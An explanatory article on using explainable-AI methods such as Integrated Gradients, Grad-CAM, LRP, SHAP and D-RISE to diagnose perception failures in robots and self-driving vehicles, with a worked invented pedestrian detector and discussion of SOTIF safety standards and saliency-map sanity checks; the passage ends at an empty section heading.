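# Explainable AI for diagnosing robot perception failures: what explanations can and cannot tell safety engineers

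## Perception failures and what an engineer needs to know about them

Explainable AI studies how to explain the outputs of machine-learning models in terms a person can follow. It matters to robotics because robots and self-driving vehicles use these models to interpret data from cameras, radars and laser scanners, and nobody wrote the rules the models apply. When a model fails, safety engineers have to find out why, how often the failure will recur, and whether their repair has worked. In ordinary software, they could step through the code to find the faulty line. But a neural network consists of millions or billions of numerical weights, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about how the network distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post.

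A perception failure is an error in the output of a robot's sensing models that matters for the robot's behaviour. Missing a pedestrian is a failure, but drawing a bounding box a few pixels too wide around one usually is not.

### From sensor data to action

The older design for a self-driving vehicle is a modular chain of separate programs. In the first stage, detection, a neural network takes a camera image or laser scan and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards entries that score below a threshold. Tracking links the remaining entries from one frame to the next to give each object an identity and a speed. Prediction estimates where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path that keeps clear of those positions, and control turns the path into steering,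 braking and acceleration. Omissions early in the chain carry through to the end. If a pedestrian never appears in the detector's list, the later stages have no track or predicted path for them, and the planner treats the road ahead as free.

This design helps with diagnosis because engineers can log what passes between the stages and compare it with what was on the road. Even then, it can be hard to tell which stage is at fault. If the detector finds a cyclist in two frames out of three and the tracker drops him, the fault could lie with either one, depending on how many missed detections the engineers required the tracker to tolerate.

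An end-to-end model replaces most or all of the chain with one trained network. A prominent example in robotics is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and text and outputs robot or vehicle actions, often with written reasoning. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a model into a perception module, a "brain" that fuses the inputs and plans, and an action module. These modules pass each other arrays of numbers that have no agreed meaning. The robot model π0 joins a vision-language network of 3 billion parameters to an action network of 300 million, and it contains no list of objects for an engineer to check. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025), which tested π0 among others, observes that end-to-end training blurs the boundaries between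 perception, planning and control. Xu and colleagues attribute the move to such models to the brittleness of modular pipelines and the hope of broader generalisation, but the move also leaves engineers with fewer points to inspect when they diagnose a failure.

### Faults, insufficiencies and the chain to a hazard

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard on functional safety, deals with malfunctions and distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. According to the definitions reproduced in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, and a failure is the loss or reduction of an element's ability to perform a function as required. An error, which comes between the two, is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. For example, a cracked solder joint in a camera is a fault, the corrupted pixels that follow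 are an error, and the loss of a usable image is a failure. The labels also depend on the level of the system being described. According to FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated driving, an error state in a subsystem can be a fault for the system that contains it. Other standards define the terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the software vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which the error comes first, possibly as a human mistake, and the fault is its manifestation in the software.

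A detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part works as designed. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. It keeps any pattern that reduces the mismatch, whether or not the pattern holds elsewhere, and situations that are rare among the examples have little influence on the result. In service, the computer uses these weights unchanged, so the detector can miss a pedestrian when a learned pattern does not hold or the situation was rare in training.

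ISO (2022) addresses this case in ISO 21448, its standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which means a limit in what engineers designed or trained a system to do, rather than a broken part. It can be an insufficiency of specification, as when the requirements omit an uncommon road sign, or a performance insufficiency, such as the limited range of a sensor. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the scene or the sensors, such as glare or an unusual location. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for the vehicle in front and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. When a system misses an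 object, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) counts the object itself as part of the triggering condition, along with the other conditions that contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or an odd appearance.

The standard's causal model then runs in steps:

1. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in one element of the vehicle, say the camera-based detector.
2. The element puts out something deficient, which ISO calls an output insufficiency.
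3. Alone or together with deficient outputs from other elements, this leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle.
4. Hazardous behaviour creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. Harm follows if the scenario contains somebody whom the vehicle can hurt and nobody gains control in time.

If a radar would normally have detected the pedestrian that the camera missed, the vehicle misbehaves only if both sensors fall short. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

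*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that these definitions are circular. Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions are meant to explain hazardous behaviour, but the standard defines both by their contribution to it. In practice, this means nobody can identify a triggering condition from the scene alone. Low sun is only what ISO calls a "potential triggering condition" until someone establishes that it contributes to the failure, and much diagnostic work involves establishing such links.

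Learned components have a further specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. In its version of the chain, quoted in *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), an AI triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, and the resulting AI error can propagate through the AI system. This vocabulary may change, since ISO has had the specification marked for revision since February 2026 and plans a separate standard for the terms, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*.

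A root cause is the earliest condition in the chain leading to a failure that engineers can act on and whose removal would have prevented the failure. Sun glare is not a root cause, even when the failure would not have happened without it, because engineers cannot control the sun. A lack of low-sun images in the training set may be one, since engineers can add them.

### An invented detector

A small hypothetical example with invented numbers will be useful for comparing methods. Suppose that a pedestrian detector accepts every detection with a score of 0.50 or more, and that the score depends only on whether a person is in view and whether crosswalk paint is in view.

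| | No crosswalk paint | Crosswalk paint |
|---|---|---|
| **No person** | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Person** | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The detector finds people at crosswalks and misses people everywhere else. Crosswalk paint is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. The detector's dependence on paint is easy to overlook because an empty crosswalk scores 0.30 and raises no false alarm. And if 95 of the 100 pedestrians in a test set stand at crosswalks, the detector finds 95% of all the pedestrians, which may look respectable.

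In ISO's terms, the triggering condition is a person away from a crosswalk, the performance insufficiency is the detector's reliance on paint, the output insufficiency is the missing entry in the list, and the hazardous behaviour is the vehicle driving on. The root cause is probably the training images, in which nearly all the pedestrians stood at crosswalks. But the four scores do not prove this, because they would look the same if the images had been varied enough and something in the network's design had favoured large, high-contrast patterns.

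### Diagnosis by replaying the logs

Engineers can learn a lot about a robot's failures without any explanation method. Zhang and colleagues ran four learned models on a two-armed robot with three cameras, on tasks such as wiping a dish, putting a sponge into a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. They also ran tests in simulation. They replayed the synchronised logs and videos of the failed trials and labelled each trial with the earliest error that led to its failure. If the gripper closed beside the sponge and the arm then drifted off course, they labelled the trial as a bad grasp.

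Of 180 annotated failures, 32% were misaligned grasps, 18% were badly timed releases or placements, 15% were trajectory drift under occlusion, and 10% were actions that did not match the instruction. Zhang and colleagues call these task-level failures and attribute the other 25% to model-level factors, including misaligned perception (9%), loss of synchronisation between planning and execution (6%) and gaps in language grounding (6%). These three shares add up to only 21%, and they give no separate figure for a fourth model-level factor, the breakdown of generalisation.

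Most of the failures were small errors of geometry or timing, and only a minority came from misreading the command. This breakdown helps a team decide what to repair first. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose an extra alignment step before the gripper closes and a contact check before it opens.

The percentages deserve some caution. The annotators refined the categories by checking one another's work, but the study does not report how often they agreed. The published success rates also imply roughly 500 failures on the real robot under training conditions alone, so the 180 cases must be only part of the total. The larger problem is that the two levels overlap. Zhang and colleagues trace grasp errors mainly to drift in visual grounding and noise in the depth sensors, so some of the 32% are also perception failures, and the 9% understates perception's role.

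In one trial, the robot was told to put the sponge in the pot but began to clean the dish. Video can show when the robot went wrong, but not whether the sight of the dish, the wording of the command or the frequency of dish-cleaning in the training data led the model to the wrong routine. Zhang and colleagues favour the training data as the explanation, but they concede that failures in many scenes are hard to attribute to a single root cause. They call for better debugging and interpretability tools to separate the possible causes.

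### Six diagnostic questions

An engineer needs to answer six questions about a failure. The questions require different evidence, and a method for answering one may not help answer the others.

1. **Which component failed?** In a modular vehicle the logs often settle this. With the invented detector, the person is missing from the very first list, so tracking and planning had nothing to work with. In an end-to-end model the question may have no clean answer.

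2. **What in the input did the output depend on?** For the invented detector the answer is the person and the paint. An engineer who has only the photograph of the missed pedestrian might just as well suspect dark clothing or a shadow.

3. **What change would have prevented the failure?** There may be several. Paint under the pedestrian's feet would have done it, and so would a threshold of 0.40, which leaves the reliance on paint untouched.

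4. **How large is the class of such failures?** One missed person on a country road could be a freak case or a sample of everyone who walks where there are no crosswalks. SOTIF work aims to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, as *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes, and a diagnosis that stops at the single case contributes little to that.

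5. **What in the training data or design produced the dependence?** Too few pedestrians away from crosswalks is one candidate. Another is an image resolution so low that a distant person covers only a few pixels, which leaves the surroundings as the better clue. New photographs would help with the first, while the second may need a different camera.

6. **Did the fix work?** In the SOTIF process, which *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies to a pedestrian emergency brake, an unacceptable response to a triggering condition forces a functional modification and an update of the requirements. The engineers then need evidence from fresh cases that the misses have become rarer, and some assurance that the retrained detector has not exchanged paint for kerbs or traffic lights.

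### Explanations, faithful and plausible

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure produces without changing the model. Its value for diagnosis depends on faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what determined the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems right to a human reader, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose the invented detector finds a pedestrian at a crosswalk and an explanation highlights only the person's outline. Most readers would accept it, but it would hide the detector's reliance on the crosswalk stripes, which could get somebody killed. An explanation that also highlighted the stripes would be more faithful, but a reviewer might dismiss it as noise. An engineer who judges explanations by eye is therefore measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness.

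Priyadershi and colleagues compare six explanation methods with the evidence that safety standards require, and sort them into correlational, example-based, causal and language-based methods. Grouping methods by what the engineer does with the model is more practical here, and it can include methods outside their six.

Attribution maps, also called saliency maps or heatmaps, give each part of the input a score meant to show how much it contributed to one output. In counterfactual and causal tests, the engineer intervenes by changing one factor while holding the rest fixed, then records how the output changes. These tests often start from an altered version of a real case, called a counterfactual. Clustering methods sort many failures into failure clusters, groups of similar cases that may share a cause. Concept and feature methods search inside the network for human-understandable properties,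 such as "close to a cyclist", or for patterns that nobody named in advance. Stated reasons are text that a model, typically a VLA, generates to explain its actions. Because the model itself generates them, they are not post-hoc explanations in the strict sense, but the same doubt about faithfulness applies to them.

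## How attribution maps are computed and what they measure

An attribution map divides one number among the parts of an input. The number can be a steering angle or a detector's confidence in a box, and the parts can be pixels, image patches or laser points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the network as a function F that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a number F(x). An attribution is then a list of n contributions to F(x), measured relative to a baseline input x′.

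The baseline represents missing input. A camera image has a value at every pixel, so treating a pixel as missing means choosing a value to replace it. Some methods leave that choice to the user, while others have a baseline built into the formula.

### Gradients

The simplest map is the gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ for pixel i, which is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives a value for every pixel. Practitioners often multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, as they would multiply each coefficient by its feature to interpret a linear model. This product assumes a baseline of zero, which usually means black, whereas the plain gradient needs no baseline because it describes only tiny changes around the actual image.

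Gradients miss an input's contribution where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the map assigns x zero attribution even though the output is entirely due to x. A detector's score can level off in the same way when the detector is already very confident about a pedestrian.

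Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual input), and for an image the path gradually brightens from black to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The distance from baseline to input is 2, so the contribution of x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. In general, the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The computation takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

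Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because the network's score for it is close to zero. With this baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for a black pixel, so a pedestrian's black coat at night gets no attribution, however much the network depends on it.

The 2017 paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only such method to satisfy certain reasonable axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. It provides four new sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of attribution methods. These axioms take the baseline as given, so an engineer still has to choose it.

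### Maps from the inner layers

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for convolutional networks, uses the network's inner layers instead of its pixels. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and produces one feature map per filter, a grid of numbers that records where the filter responded. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such layer, whose features are the most abstract ones that still have a position in the image. It first computes a weight for each feature map and then adds the maps together:

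wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ)

In these formulas, y is the score for the class of interest, Aₖ(i, j) is the response of filter k at grid position (i, j), Z is the number of grid positions, and L is the finished map. A high value in L means that features that raise the score on average were active at that position. Grad-CAM has no explicit baseline, but because it multiplies each filter's response by a weight, it treats a response of zero as the absence of that feature.

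The Grad-CAM map is coarse. It has 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and a distant pedestrian might not fill one. Grad-CAM also applies a ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero to keep other classes out of the map. When a network misses a pedestrian, the map therefore omits whatever lowered the pedestrian score.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output score and hands it back through the network layer by layer. In the basic rule, which *Combining 3D skeleton data and deep convolutional neural network for balance assessment* sets out, each neuron passes its relevance down in proportion to what it received from below:

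Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, zᵢⱼ is what neuron i in the lower layer contributed to neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions. If neuron j has a relevance of 0.6 and received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, those neurons get relevances of 0.45 and 0.15. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which *What is relevant in a text document?* calls the conservation principle. Positive relevance at a pixel counts in favour of the class, and negative relevance counts against it.

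The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to only 0.1, so the two neurons get 18 and −17.4. Practitioners therefore add a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 in its classification layer. This shrinks the two values to about 1.64 and −1.58, but they now sum to about 0.05 instead of 0.6, so conservation no longer holds.

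LRP also has an implicit baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017) show in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT, a related method, with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that produce the same output for every possible input, because the result depends on the networks' internal structure. An engineer who merged two layers to speed up a detector could therefore get a different map even though the detections were unchanged.

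### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that lacks feature i, n is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds when the features are introduced one at a time in random order.

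The invented pedestrian detector has two features, a person and crosswalk paint. With "absent" as the baseline for both, the score starts at 0.10. For the detected pedestrian, who stands on a crosswalk, there are two orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Person adds | Paint adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person, then paint | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Paint, then person | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
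| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The two averages add up to 0.70, which is 0.80 minus the starting score of 0.10. The person alone would add 0.30 and the paint alone would add 0.20. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the calculation splits it equally between them.

In the missed case there is a person and no paint. The paint is already at its baseline, so it adds nothing in either order and gets 0. The person gets 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The person gets the larger attribution in both maps, so an engineer comparing them might conclude that this pedestrian was only slightly harder to see. Neither map shows that the detector missed the pedestrian because the paint was absent.

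The zero follows from the choice of baseline. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP values are Shapley values that define absence differently. They treat a feature outside S as unknown, and v(S) is the model's average output given the features in S. If all four combinations of person and paint are equally common, the average score is 0.40. In the missed scene, the person gets 0.175 and the lack of paint gets −0.175, which cancel because this scene's score also happens to be 0.40. The SHAP values show that the missing paint lowered the score, but only because somebody listed crosswalk paint as a feature in advance. In a map over pixels, the negative values would presumably fall on bare asphalt, and few readers would take them to mean "no crosswalk here".

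Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n features, which is infeasible when the features are pixels. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. For images, the features are usually superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Kernel SHAP normally assumes that the features are independent. In the invented training data they are far from independent, since nearly every pedestrian stands on a crosswalk, so the averages would include many scenes of a kind that was very rare in training.

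Two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of x₁ = x₂ = 0 and an input of x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, the smaller value, while the Shapley calculation attributes half to each input. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

### One box among many

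Each of these methods explains a single number, but an object detector outputs many. For each candidate box, it outputs the corner coordinates, a probability for each class and often an "objectness" score, which is the probability that the box contains any object. It then discards boxes that fall below the score threshold or overlap a higher-scoring box.

Applying a classifier's attribution method to one of a detector's class probabilities can highlight objects other than the one being explained. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) tried this with Grad-CAM on YOLOv3, a detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. Grad-CAM highlighted every object of a similar category instead of only the one in the chosen box, because each of YOLOv3's final feature maps holds information about many detections.

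Their own method, D-RISE, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It extends a technique for classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, had introduced, and it works as follows:

1. The engineer describes the detection to explain as a target: a box, a class and an objectness of 1.
2. The program generates several thousand random masks. Each begins as a coarse grid, typically 16 × 16, in which every cell is visible with probability 0.5. The program enlarges the grid to the size of the image, smooths it and shifts it by a random amount.
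3. It runs the detector on each masked image, in which the hidden regions are black.
4. It compares every candidate box with the target and keeps the highest similarity as the weight of that mask.
5. It adds up the masks, each multiplied by its weight.

The similarity between target t and candidate j is a product of three factors:

s = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

IoU is the area that the boxes Lₜ and Lⱼ share, divided by the total area they cover. The cosine term measures how similar their class probabilities, Pₜ and Pⱼ, are, and Oⱼ is the candidate's objectness. Because the factors are multiplied, a candidate in the wrong place or with the wrong class gets a low score. With 5,000 masks on a Tesla V100 graphics card, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage detector. The same runs can be used to explain every box in an image.

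Apart from scale, a D-RISE score is the average similarity over the masks that leave a pixel visible, so even an irrelevant pixel gets a positive score. The scores are therefore not shares of the output, and only the differences between them are informative. If the similarity equals the invented detector's score, and each mask either fully shows or fully hides the person, and likewise the paint, then in the detected scene the person averages 0.60, the paint 0.55 and a patch of sky 0.40.

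D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed, because the engineer can write the target by hand. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for an undetected backpack, and the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that the network probably picked up the relevant features and lost the object in a later step, such as the removal of overlapping boxes. A map with no relevant highlights would suggest that the network never learned the features. This reading can mislead, as it would with the invented detector. In the missed scene, the person averages 0.40 and everything else 0.25, so the map highlights the person and the engineer would look for the fault in the later steps. The actual fault is the detector's dependence on paint, which the map doesn't reveal because masks can hide paint but not add it.

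Gradient methods need an output to start from, and a missed object has none in the final list of detections. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot explain a missed object at all, but an engineer with access to the discarded candidates could start from the 0.40 score that fell below the threshold.

In *On the black-box explainability of object detection models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) applied D-RISE to two robot workcells, one where a person works beside a robot arm and one where an arm assembles battery kits. Their detector, YOLOv8, outputs only the most likely class for each box by default, so they had to drop the class factor from the similarity, which means a candidate in the right place with the wrong label counts as a match. In the battery scenes, which contained several identical batteries, the brightest point of the map fell inside the right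 battery every time with D-RISE, but in only 1.4% of cases with the original RISE, which produces one map for the whole class. This comparison is limited because D-RISE gets the location of the box as part of its target and the battery data consisted of seven images.

Newer methods mostly refine the masks. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, discusses D-CLOSE and BODEM alongside D-RISE. Andres and colleagues describe D-CLOSE as segmenting the image at several levels of detail to reduce noise, and BODEM as working from coarse masks to fine ones and needing only box coordinates from the detector.

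### Laser points and steering angles

A lidar scanner produces a cloud of points, each with three coordinates and a brightness. Some lidar detectors first group the points into columns or cells using a step that has no gradient, so gradient-based methods cannot trace a detection back to individual points. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, therefore remove points at random and observe how the detection changes. A point's score is the average similarity between the original detection and its closest match, over all runs that kept the point.

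OccAM divides space into small cubes and removes all the points in a cube together, because removing points one by one would take far too many runs and would almost never hide something as large as the whole side of a car. It rotates and shifts the grid between runs so that the scores still differ from point to point. A car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one at 50 metres, so OccAM removes a larger share of the near cubes. Otherwise the detector would lose every distant car, and the near ones would hardly be disturbed. The similarity between two detections is zero unless their classes match and their boxes overlap, and it also depends on confidence and on differences in position, rotation and size.

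The baseline here is a missing laser return, which is more natural than a black patch in a photograph. Schinagl and colleagues note that neighbouring points often vanish together in real scans when one object blocks another. Removing points imitates this imperfectly, because a real obstacle would add returns of its own.

Attribution maps have been studied less for networks that output steering or arm movements. Selvaraju and colleagues say that Grad-CAM works for any differentiable output and mention reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act from rewards, but they applied it to image classification, captioning and answering questions about images. The same formulas can be applied to a steering angle, but the results have to be interpreted somewhat differently. If positive angles mean left, Grad-CAM's ReLU keeps only the features that push the car to the left, so an engineer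 investigating a swerve to the right has to reverse the sign of the output first. Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the actual angle and the angle the network outputs for a black image, which need not be zero. Even an angle of zero is hardly a neutral baseline, because it is a command to drive straight. A robot arm needs a separate map for each number in its command.

An attribution map computed for the robot's command also covers the whole network. If the pedestrian's pixels have low scores for the braking output, perception may have failed, or the later layers may have given the pedestrian too little weight.

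### Attention weights and other mismatches

Many current vision networks, and the language models inside VLAs, are transformers. A transformer for images cuts the picture into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly updates every token with a mixture of the others. The attention weights are the proportions of that mixture, so they add up to 1. The network already computes them when it runs, and as a heatmap they look just like an attribution map.

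Attention weights measure how much of one token enters another at a given step. A patch can have a weight of 0.9 and still make no difference to the output if later layers cancel its contribution. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a pedestrian from evidence against one. They are also not specific to any output, so the same weights apply whether the engineer wants to know about "pedestrian" or "lamp post".

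Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers into one map, and a later method, Transformer Attribution, adds a form of relevance propagation to make the map specific to a class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared both on image classifiers. Transformer Attribution did better on all four measures, even though the version of rollout tested already includes gradients. A version of Grad-CAM for transformers came last on every measure, perhaps because Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional feature maps. LRP also has a compatibility problem, because someone has to write a propagation rule for every new type of layer.

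The same comparison suggests that Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and SHAP, all about a decade old, are still the standard points of reference for convolutional networks. Iterated Integrated Attributions, a 2023 extension of Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, performed best. However, three of the comparison's four authors helped develop that method, and they tested no object detectors, so the ranking is weak evidence about which method to use on a robot.

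### Why this output rather than that one

Elisha and colleagues argue that people misread saliency maps partly because nobody has specified which question the map is meant to answer. They distinguish pointwise questions, such as "why husky?", from contrastive ones, such as "why husky and not shih-tzu?". They also distinguish questions about single classes from questions about groups, since "why husky?" calls for different evidence from "why dog?". On the road, the group can matter more, since a planner may have to brake whether the object is a cyclist or a pedestrian.

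By default, most attribution methods produce pointwise maps, which explain a single class score. To get a contrastive map, Elisha and colleagues instead explain the difference between two class scores, f_A − f_B. For Grad-CAM they also leave out the final ReLU, so that the map keeps features that favour class B. Petsiuk and colleagues made a similar comparison with D-RISE when a detector mistook a television for a microwave. They made a map for each label and subtracted one from the other, and the difference suggested that the television's surroundings caused the confusion.

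A missed detection calls for a contrastive explanation of why the detector found no pedestrian rather than a pedestrian. A map of the evidence for "pedestrian" concerns an output that did not occur. If the detector labelled the person as a lamp post, the difference between the "lamp post" and "pedestrian" scores is a sensible place to start.

Contrasting the outputs does not help with the invented detector, however, because it has only one score, s. The only alternative to "pedestrian" is "no pedestrian", which scores 1 − s. The difference is 2s − 1, so its Shapley values in the missed scene are twice the old ones, 0.60 for the person and 0 for the paint. The useful contrast is between the missed scene and one in which the detector finds the person. An engineer can create that other scene by adding a crosswalk to the picture and running the detector again.

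## Whether an attribution map can be trusted

An attribution map that highlights the pedestrian does not prove that the detector relied on the pedestrian. Engineers commonly conclude that it did, and then that it will detect pedestrians elsewhere. That second conclusion can be false even when the map is correct. With the invented detector, the person at the crosswalk gets a larger Shapley value than the paint, yet the detector misses everyone who stands elsewhere.

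### Where the map falls

Andres and colleagues used two measures of whether a map falls on an object in their robot workcells. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object's box. An energy-based version measures the share of the map's total score inside the box. For people working beside the robot arm, the peak of the D-RISE map was inside the box in 87.5% of cases, but only about 20% of the map's total score was. Part of this gap arises because D-RISE gives even irrelevant pixels a positive score.

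Both measures compare the map with where a human expects the evidence to be, so they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Andres and colleagues also tried LIME, which hides random superpixels and fits a simple linear model to the detector's responses. For the robot's gripper, the share of the map inside the box was about twice as large with LIME as with D-RISE (2.2% against 1.1%). But when they erased the highest-scoring pixels first, the gripper detection collapsed faster with D-RISE's ranking, which suggests that D-RISE was better at identifying the pixels that mattered. They had only 18 test images, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as a ranking of the two methods.

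### Whether the map depends on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some attribution maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector would outline a pedestrian, but it has no learned weights, so its output contains no information about any particular network. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

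The model-randomisation test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, recomputes the map and compares it with the original. In the main version, Adebayo and colleagues started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until no learned weights remained. In another, they randomised each layer separately. They tested several image classifiers, from Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, to small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The label-randomisation test compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. The second network can only memorise its training images. It classified more than 95% of them correctly but did no better than guessing on new images.

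Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

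The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. When they used absolute values, as many heatmap displays do, the similarity remained high, and the bird in one test picture was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel values, so the structure of the picture remains visible in the map whatever the network computes. An engineer who checked such a map by eye could mistake a network with randomised layers for a working one.

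Later work has weakened the test considerably. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score. The test often uses a similarity index called SSIM, and one factor in it is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. A map that keeps half its structure after randomisation has a covariance of 0.5, and the factor is about 0.50. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of 0, and the factor is about 0.005. Low similarity counts as success, so the noise wins. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they did so well in 2018.

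Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when weights are randomised from the top layer down, because the lower layers stay intact for most of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the network cannot respond to it whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. If randomisation hardly changes the output, it should not change the explanation much either.

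The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these pictures because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a network with random weights.

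None of these critics disputes that a useful map must depend on the network's weights. A map that stays the same when all the weights are random is useless for debugging, at least on that task. But passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, and the scores should not be used to rank methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to detectors, where the same cautions presumably apply.

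### Deleting what the map highlights

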